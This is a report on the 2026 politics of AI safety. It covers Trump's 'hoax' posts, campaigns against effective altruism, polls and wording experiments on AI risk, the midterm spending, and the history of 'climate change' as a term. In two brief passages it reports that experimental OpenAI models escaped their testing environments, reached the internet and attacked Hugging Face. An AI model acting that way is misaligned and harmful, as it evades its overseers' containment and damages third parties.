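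The new vocabulary did not settle which camp the coalition belonged to. By November 2026, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, listed it as a pro-AI ally of the venture capitalists who oppose regulation. Conservative opponents of data centers were also linked to the left. In July 2026, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, claimed that the left was backing the rebels within the readers' own party. The effort to mark criticism of AI as left-wing had therefore begun before the events of that September.

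### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He announced his departure in seven posts on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

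The public had other reasons to worry. OpenAI had recently reported that experimental models had escaped their testing environments, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. On September 12 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI echoed him. Stocks fell amid the alarm, according to *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP story published by RTL Today.

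Trump answered on September 14 with six posts on his network, Truth Social. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. He called it wilder than the "RUSSIA HOAX" or the "Global Warming Scam", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The comparisons made the posts an effective cue, because supporters who already thought the Russia investigation was a fraud, or who distrusted warnings about the climate, could decide what to think of the new warnings without knowing anything about AI. Politicians' responses gave voters of both parties a cue. Vance and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed the president, while Democrats called on Congress to act, as Stan (2026) reported the next day in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*.

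Other officials blamed effective altruism for the push for AI safety. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", in which groups linked to effective altruism promote rules that would make the country less competitive. His phrase adapts Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex" and implies that the people issuing warnings are motivated by money. Mathur recounts that another post, on September 16, said the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s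 pro-AI meme campaign*, described the posts as an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Conservative outlets quickly repeated the message. *Trump: AI Doom Talk Mirrors Russia and Impeachment Hoaxes* (Clark, 2026) reported the president's comparison the day he made it. A day later, *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026) presented "AI doomerism" as a psychological operation. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) tied Anthropic to the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been effective altruism's most famous supporter until he was convicted of fraud.

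Effective altruism was an easier target than AI safety because few voters had heard of the movement, and much of what they could learn about it helped the administration's case. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left, and add that some members have advocated open borders. The movement does have ties to AI safety, but neither those ties nor its members' politics affect whether people can control an advanced AI system.

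People with quite different politics attacked effective altruism in the same month. On September 18, Torres (2026) called it "a dangerous cult" that would gain billions of dollars when Anthropic sold shares to the public, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear was heartfelt, but argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to an organized network of "doomers" before joining either company and had timed his exit with its support. The left-leaning site Talking Points Memo asked *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* Contempt for effective altruism was therefore a less reliable sign of a person's party than use of the word "hoax".

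On September 21, Trump dismissed the warnings again and, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), promised to speed up "super intelligence", a name his government adopted for AI that month.

### Who spread the attacks

Tyler Johnston tried to find out how much of this was spontaneous. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes using keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. Johnston sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third criticized METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each became much more frequent immediately after Coxon resigned.

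Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, and *All-In*, a podcast with White House connections. The White House also reposted the Pentagon's slogan. But some of the most frequent posters had no known connection to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed talk of AI risk as hype from AI companies.

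The study is better evidence of who took part than of coordination. Accounts that follow the same news will react to it at the same time, so a sudden rise after the most widely read resignation in the industry's history would have happened without a plan. The keyword searches were designed to find attacks, so they cannot show how large a part those attacks played in the wider argument. AI tools can also mistake sarcasm or quotation for agreement. One of the nine "lines of attack" is that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation, which is an ordinary legal argument that a person could make without hostility toward anyone.

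Another analysis, *AI discourse analyzed*, chose accounts first and then looked for camps among them. It ranked accounts by influence, took up to 1,000 recent tweets from each of about 740 of them, and used an AI model to summarize and group their views. The five main groups included "The Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and "The High P(doom)ers" ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of doom). The same method could show whether the attacks dominated the discussion in September 2026 or came from one part of it, although it too depends on an AI model's reading of people's opinions.

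Johnston also has a stake in the dispute, because he runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where the study appeared. A later Model Republic article, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026), found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles favorable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, which has the same backers as Leading the Future. Most posts disclosed nothing, so the finding rests largely on inference.

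The groups under suspicion describe their work as a correction. Alliance for the Future says on its website that this is the moment when AI "is defined in the minds of both the public and of legislators", and that it wants policy to be based on a concrete understanding of the technology. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told the *New York Post* that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting doomerism without regard for the consequences, chiefly that America would lose the global AI race. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting the message of AI risk and that they deserve skepticism too.

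### China and the safety movement's money

The administration's argument about China deserves an answer whatever one thinks of its slogans, and someone who believes everything in Coxon's posts could still accept the argument. If the United States slows down alone, it may give up economic growth and military advantage without making anyone safer, because Chinese companies would still build the same systems.

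The argument is strongest against a slowdown by one country and much weaker against an agreement that both governments could check, or against tests that delay a release by a few weeks. Nolan and Forlini report that Trump also rejected an international slowdown. He wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. A day earlier, China's minister of state security had written that AI endangered the country's national security. But in the same article, the minister also called AI the "main battleground" of technological competition, which supports Trump's view that the two countries are in a race.

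Critics of the safety movement also object that too few donors pay for it. A blog post, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, quotes the *New York Post*'s summary of a Bull Moose Project report. The report describes a tight network around Coefficient Giving, the funder associated with former Facebook executive Dustin Moskovitz. According to the report, the network had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. More than $611 million had gone to political candidates, safety organizations and "dark money" groups, which do not have to name their donors, and 99.8 percent of the candidates were Democrats.

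The blogger calls the *Post*'s account deceptive, and the figures do need careful interpretation. The $611 million combines campaign donations with grants to nonprofits, so the 99.8 percent applies to only an unspecified part of it. Coefficient Giving also pays for work on global health and farm animals, so its total spending is a poor measure of its spending on AI.

Still, outsiders have a fair complaint if the same few donors fund the research that identifies a danger, the groups that lobby for rules against it, and the organizations that would check whether companies comply. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes this complaint about plans to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. It compares them to disinformation experts who, in its view, censored social media while claiming to be neutral. It describes METR as Anthropic's favored evaluator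 and objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. Legislators would learn more by asking who pays the evaluators, who else could do the work, and who could overrule them than by asking what an evaluator thinks about immigration.

The companies' critics can make the same complaint about the other side. According to Gage, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. People with shared origins can still join different camps. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Brockman reportedly once organized a reading group for LessWrong, the forum where many of the "doomers" first met.

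### From "pause" to "pace"

People who want AI to advance more slowly have looked for words with fewer political associations. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all AI labs to "pause" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed, but Altman and Amodei did not. In September 2026 Amodei titled an essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Johnston reports that Altman and Musk also endorsed "pacing". More than 1,000 employees of AI labs had backed the idea in July.

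People who had refused to sign up for a "pause" accepted "pace", but the two words mean different things. A pause stops certain work on a certain date, while pacing lets the work continue at a speed that somebody considers manageable, so a company can support pacing while training its next model. paddo described what Amodei published as "a plan to keep building". Circumstances had also changed. By 2026, AI models had broken out of their testing environments and attacked another company, so it would be rash to credit the new word for the wider support.

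The milder word also did little to soften the opposition. News agencies reported that Amodei had called for a slowdown, and in Ireland the next day Trump described people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force. Reporters replace unfamiliar terms with familiar ones, and opponents respond to what they think a proposal would do.

Advocates disagree about what language would work better. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends starting with democratic consent, because companies and investors are shaping the rules for a technology that will affect everyone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement's demands are too timid for a mass audience, and that anger at billionaires will rally far more people than a carefully hedged request, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else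 does. Appealing to democratic consent might reassure policymakers. Anger at billionaires might draw more people to protests, but it has political associations of its own.

The word "human" has appealed to several camps at once. In the week of Trump's posts, Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct", which said that AI should not exceed human control. Littlejohn had written about human agency when defending a conservative coalition. So far the word is not tied to any one party. Only an experiment that varied the wording could show whether it persuades anyone.

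### How far voters followed

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, starting ten days after Trump's "hoax" posts, so the results offer a test of the new cues. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the true share of Republicans may be no more than half, but the gap between the parties is far too large to be due to chance.

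The same survey found much closer agreement between the parties on a question nearer to Trump's central message, which was that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The shares of Republicans and Democrats were similar, so two weeks of ridicule from the president had not made human control a Democratic cause. The phrase is broad, however, and people may have chosen it for different reasons. One respondent mentioned the *Terminator* films to the AP but was more worried about self-driving trucks.

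His argument about China had not won over most of the public either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of adults considered competition with China highly important, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to do so. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. The Democrats gained little from this, since 23 percent of adults trusted them more on the subject, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own side would do better. Voters are less likely to follow their party's cues on AI when they are unsure that it knows what it is doing.

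The Pew Research Center reported in late 2025 that Republicans and Democrats had become about equally likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, whereas Republicans had been more worried in earlier surveys. Together with the AP-NORC result, this suggests that Republicans have gone from more worried than Democrats to less worried. The comparison is rough, because Pew asked about feelings and AP-NORC asked about speed. The change, if real, may also have causes other than labels like "doomer", since voters tend to be more relaxed about the country's direction when their own party holds the White House.

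Public opinion as a whole moved against the administration. *The Influence Machine* reports that in Quinnipiac polls the share of Americans who expected AI to do "more harm than good" rose from 44 percent to 55 percent in the year to March 2026. That year began soon after Vance's speech and included the order on "woke AI". Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll from September in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and observe that hostility to AI seemed to have grown during the campaign against effective altruism. The cues were too weak to reverse the trend, but this does not show that the campaign backfired, because news of Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack could also have turned people against AI.

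### The 2026 midterms

Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate, spent $72.3 million in the November elections on behalf of one side or the other in the AI debate, by Gage's count. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million spent by groups backed by opponents of regulation in the technology industry. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network that supported safety candidates.

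That network backed candidates of both parties through separate committees, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Neither name includes the term AI. Four of its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 1047. Four of its Republicans lost House races, and the only one who won was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it chose.

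The results don't show that Republican voters punished candidates for their association with AI safety, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day and Republicans lost in many districts where nobody had mentioned the subject. Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was going to win anyway. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as one would expect if party mattered far more than either candidate's position on AI.

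A separate group of populist committees attacked 11 candidates with ties to the AI industry, and all 11 lost. Most were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the committees' money is hard to separate from that of the wave against Republicans. The wave does not explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, a Democrat, but many things can decide a single race.

The advertisements in one Democratic primary suggest that the camps' vocabulary has a limited audience. The first target of the Leading the Future network was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had proposed safety standards for AI companies in the RAISE Act. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* judged that the attack had helped him by making him better known. The ads accused him of "enabling ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, rather than of being a doomer, evidently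 because immigration enforcement was the more damaging association among Democratic voters. The accusation was based on his past work for the data company Palantir, which one of the network's own donors had co-founded.

Data centers united voters whom the AI labels might have divided. Local communities in ten states voted on 41 ballot measures about them, and the industry lost 40. These votes concerned land, electricity and water as well as AI, so they are weak evidence of fear of superintelligence. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question did not separate AI from data centers. Researchers would have to compare Republican candidates with similar Republicans in similar districts who had no AI money behind them to find out whether the safety label hurt them.

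## What wording does to public opinion about AI

Researchers can use wording experiments, but not election results, to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the candidate associated with it. Most experiments that change a single word are about trust in software. Experiments about catastrophe usually change the whole message, so it is harder to tell how much a single word mattered.

### Changing only the name of a system

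In a 2019 report, GovAI, a research center then based at Oxford, described asking people which applications use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". It randomly assigned each person one of the four terms to test whether the terms bring different applications to mind. If they do, people may answer questions about "AI" and "automation" differently simply because they are thinking of different things.

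Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, described the same decision-making software to participants, most of them in the UK, and changed only its name, using "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program" and other terms. In two studies, with 397 and 622 people, the name affected how complex the software seemed and how much people trusted it, but made no detectable difference on some other measures. These results come from before ChatGPT, when "artificial intelligence" may have suggested science fiction more than a phone app.

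A later experiment also found that names matter, though it is only a loose replication because it used different names. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared "algorithm" with "chatbot", among other terms. In the first study, 115 people said whose advice they would prefer on stock prices and on romantic attraction. In the second, 568 people received advice under one randomly chosen name, and the researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice. Someone who first guessed $100, heard $120 and settled on $110 had moved halfway. People followed an "algorithm" more than a "chatbot" on both kinds of task. But many people have used a chatbot that made things up, so participants may have been judging a product they knew rather than reacting to the word itself.

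Human-like language had a less consistent effect. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) asked 954 people which of two fictional products they would trust more. Some descriptions made the software sound like a person and others did not. Particular combinations of human-like language and product influenced trust more than the language alone did, so predicting a term's effect requires knowing what it describes.

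None of these experiments asked about a law. Someone who trusts an "algorithm" more than a "chatbot" may want either of them regulated.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the term "existential risk" often say that it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and published the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

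Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic threat, another only about its present harms, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

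The catastrophe headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31, but the evidence for that increase was weaker.

The results for present harms were mixed. In the first study, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points out of five, the opposite of what distraction would produce. In the second, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten. That fall was the main sign of distraction, but it is weak evidence. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four of those would appear to succeed by luck. Once they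 corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance. In the third and largest study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, a change small enough to be chance. A calculation from that study's published figures indicates that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

The experiment is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm at once. It is poor evidence about the effect of the phrase "existential risk", because the groups read about different events rather than the same events in different words. It also cannot show whether the effect lasted. The experiment does not settle the dispute about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while a minister with one team of advisers has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the result counts against distraction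 in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The participants came from Prolific, a site where people sign up to take studies, and were balanced for gender and ideology but not drawn at random from the population. Who took part matters more for this finding than for the comparison between groups.

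### Messages meant to make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages warning about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

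The method forces some theme to finish last, even if every message works. Respondents never compared a message with no message, so a warning about extinction might still win more signatures than no warning. The ranking also depends on only three messages per theme. One message about a chatbot therapist, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Without it, that average was about zero, the middle of the scale. One or two weak messages could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

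The paper's summary also overstates its results. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say they want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation. That gives them a reason to look for the most effective message, but no obvious reason to prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction.

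Their other evidence is about how events affected Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This suggests that a death people could picture did more to raise interest in regulation than any choice of words, although searches show curiosity rather than support for a law.

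An earlier survey shows that people can disagree with a warning about extinction for reasons other than the word "extinction". In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement. Of those who disagreed, 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while many others objected to "priority" because they thought other threats were more urgent.

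### Two polls on harm and good

Most of what politicians hear about public opinion comes from ordinary polls, which ask everyone the same question. Comparing two of these polls gives a rough idea of how wording can affect the answers. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm, and in May Gallup, working with Bentley University, asked nearly the same question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares these two surveys with three others. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives Gallup's figure for harm as "nearly four in 10", which appears in the table as 39 percent.

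| Answer | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Bentley-Gallup, May 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 55% | about 39% | 16 points |
| More good than harm | 34% | 9% | 25 points |
| Neither | 11% | about 52% | 41 points |

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults and Gallup surveyed 3,270, so sampling error could account for only 3 or 4 points of the gap on harm. Timing makes the gap slightly harder to explain. Quinnipiac's figure for harm had risen by 11 points over the previous year, and Gallup asked about seven weeks later, so Gallup should have found a little more pessimism.

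That leaves at least 12 points on harm, and more than 20 on good, to be explained by differences in how the pollsters asked. The most likely cause is that Gallup offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac did not. But Quinnipiac's interviewers also questioned people by telephone, while Gallup's panel answered online. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and someone may expect AI to harm the country without expecting it to harm them. Wording, including the choice of answers, could explain nearly the whole gap, but two polls are not enough to determine how much the middle answer contributed.

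Three other surveys suggest that offering a middle answer lowers the share of optimists. In Pew Research Center (2026), 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42 percent expected AI's effects on the country over the next decade to be negative and 17 percent expected them to be positive. Another 32 percent in that survey said equally positive and negative, according to the Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that a majority called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent positive. Optimists made up 17 percent or less wherever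 pollsters offered a middle answer, compared with 34 percent in the Quinnipiac poll, which did not offer one.

If the two polls in the table differed only in whether they offered a middle answer, about three-quarters of the optimists would have chosen it when it was available, compared with fewer than a third of the pessimists. Optimists about AI seem to hold their view less firmly than pessimists do.

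Quinnipiac found that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good, while Gallup found that about six in ten do not. Advocates of regulation can accurately quote the first result and opponents the second. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Roser compared, so the wording changed the size of the lead but not which side had it. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to take, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

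Changes in wording can also make a trend harder to interpret. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. But in 2021 Pew first gave people a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", a more reassuring phrase than "AI". Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests a real change of mood. To rule out wording as a cause, Pew would have had to ask half of its respondents the old question and the other half the new one in the same week.

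### "Human survival", "superintelligence" and "safety" in poll questions

Answers to questions about the gravest risks are especially sensitive to wording, because few people have settled views on them. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that Pew avoids terms like "algorithmic bias" with the general public and often offers "not sure" as an answer. On some questions about AI, up to about a fifth of people choose it. Without that option, some of them would presumably pick an answer based on the question's wording.

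In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Because the question includes both "could" and "potentially", someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably say yes. The result shows that many people are worried, but not how likely they think extinction is. The poll also found that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans.

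"Superintelligence" has recently become more ambiguous in polls. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported an October poll in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. By then the federal government had been calling ordinary AI "super intelligence" for weeks, so some respondents may have thought the question was about the chatbot they used at work. Probably few did, since EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reported that the older name still led Google searches in all 50 states. If the government's name catches on, the same poll question will start to measure opinion about ordinary AI.

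The word "safety" remained popular with Republicans even at the height of the campaign against the AI safety movement. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on September 15 and 16, directly after Trump's "hoax" posts, asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation in AI. Seventy-six percent chose safety, as did 73 percent of Republicans. The published results do not identify the pollster or the sponsor. Almost nobody opposes "safety," and a question that set "safety rules" against "beating China" might have divided the parties. Still, the result suggests that Republicans who distrust the "AI safety" movement do not dislike the word itself.

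Wording also affects which policy people choose. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A poll that offered only "stop" and "continue" would miss that preference and show more support for whichever option people found less objectionable.

None of these polls tests one term against another, such as "existential risk" against "catastrophic risk" or "AI safety" against "AI security", and only a wording experiment could do that.

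### Party cues

Party labels can change what people say about a policy, regardless of how it is worded. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Germans and Americans about four kinds of moderation, or limits on what AI systems produce, for purposes such as safety and reducing bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than others to favor all four. According to the paper, this is consistent with voters following party cues, because the parties' leaders take similar positions. But people also choose parties that already share their values, so a Green voter might favor limits on AI without having heard a Green politician mention them.

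*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) maps which survey answers go together and finds that support for legal rules was closely linked to whether people thought the EU's existing regulation was appropriate. It concludes that citizens do more than follow partisan cues. But the evidence is observational, and a party leader's criticism may have convinced some people that the existing rules were inadequate.

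Comparing polls from before and after Trump's posts does not solve the problem. In June 2026, Pew found 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 7 points. In late September, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI was developing too fast. These results do not show that the president's cue tripled the gap, because the questions differed and the second was about the pace of AI development, which the president had just attacked slowing down.

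An experiment on partisan cues would describe one policy, such as a rule that companies must test large models before release, and attribute it at random to Trump, to Democratic leaders or to nobody. The group that saw no name would be a weak baseline, because many people now supply a name themselves. In *Trump and AI*, 55 percent of voters thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, and only 13 percent thought the reverse. A small effect could therefore mean that the cue does not matter, or that people had already linked the policy to a leader without it. Cues would be easier to study on an AI policy that no leader has yet discussed.

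### Legislators and competing messages

Legislators are harder to recruit than the public, but one large field experiment reached them. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some legislators received a story, such as one about Robert Williams's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error or one about competition with China. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the material and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

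The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that emails with stories and emails with expert information increased legislators' engagement by similar amounts, 28 and 34 percent over the control group. Emails about ethical and social issues were as effective as emails about the economy and international competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to respond.

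The percentages are relative. If 5 in 100 offices had responded to the plain email, a 30 percent increase would mean 6 or 7 in 100. A click shows only that somebody in the office was curious, and that person may have been an aide. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when a state legislator was very unlikely to have heard AI safety described as one party's issue. They also varied whole messages instead of single terms. The experiment shows that framing affects legislators' attention, but not that calling a bill "AI security" instead of "AI safety" would win a vote.

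Other studies of officials measure their views without varying the wording. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys from 2022 and 2023 to show that party predicts officials' views on AI policy, and notes that few studies cover political elites. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Such studies can show where the parties disagree, but not whether a bill's title contributed to the disagreement.

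In experiments published in 2007 on a dispute over urban growth, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that a strong argument moved opinion when presented alone, but that strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out. Most of the AI experiments present only one side, whereas voters may hear both that AI could cause extinction and that this idea is a hoax, and legislators may hear both claims from lobbyists. A more realistic test would send legislative offices the same bill summary under different names, include an opponent's reply, and ask again some weeks later.

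## What happened to "global warming" and "climate change"

A word's effect on opinion may change as politicians take it up, and a single experiment cannot detect that change. Researchers have not yet tested any AI term repeatedly over many years, but they have tested "global warming" and "climate change" this way. They were comparing the two terms in American surveys by 2009 and continued as Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on the subject.

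### Two scientific terms

Climate scientists use "global warming" for the rise in the average temperature at the earth's surface. "Climate change" covers that rise and everything that comes with it, including changes in rainfall and sea level. NASA JPL's *What's in a Name?* (2008) recounts that researchers used to speak of "inadvertent climate modification", because for most of the 1970s nobody knew whether warming from carbon dioxide would outweigh possible cooling from airborne industrial particles. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney found no reason to doubt that rising carbon dioxide would change the climate. Its report dropped the old phrase and used the two newer terms as scientists do today.

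Both terms are older than the political argument about them. NASA JPL credits "global warming" to a 1975 article by the geochemist Wallace Broecker, but Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, traces it to J. Murray Mitchell in 1961. "Climate change" appeared in newspapers even earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why are they calling it 'climate change' now?* cites a 1955 advertisement for a book that promised "big profits" to people who prepared for the "great climate change". "Global warming" became the popular name after June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect was very probably causing the warming already observed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded that year, used "climate change" instead.

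Many people nevertheless believe that their opponents invented the term "climate change". Donald Trump wrote in January 2014 that cold weather had forced the "global warming HOAXSTERS" to adopt it. Young (2025) makes the opposite claim in *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*, that an adviser to President George W. Bush coined the term in 2002.

### Luntz's memo

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, recommended the term "climate change" but did not coin it. In a memo from about 2002, he warned Republicans that the environment was probably the issue on which they were most vulnerable. He advised them to say "climate change" because it was "less frightening" than "global warming". A focus group participant had said that climate change "sounds like you're going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale". Luntz also preferred "conservationist" to "environmentalist". He described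 the memo's wording as "tested", though the participant's remark is weak evidence.

Luntz recommended arguments as well as names. He told Republicans to talk about what regulation would cost pensioners, truckers and loggers, and to call for research on cleaner fuels instead of a treaty. Legal Planet's *Marketing climate change policies* (2009) objects most to his also advising them to emphasize scientific uncertainty, even though he had written that "the scientific debate is closing". If the memo did change public opinion, it would be hard to tell whether the new name or these arguments changed it.

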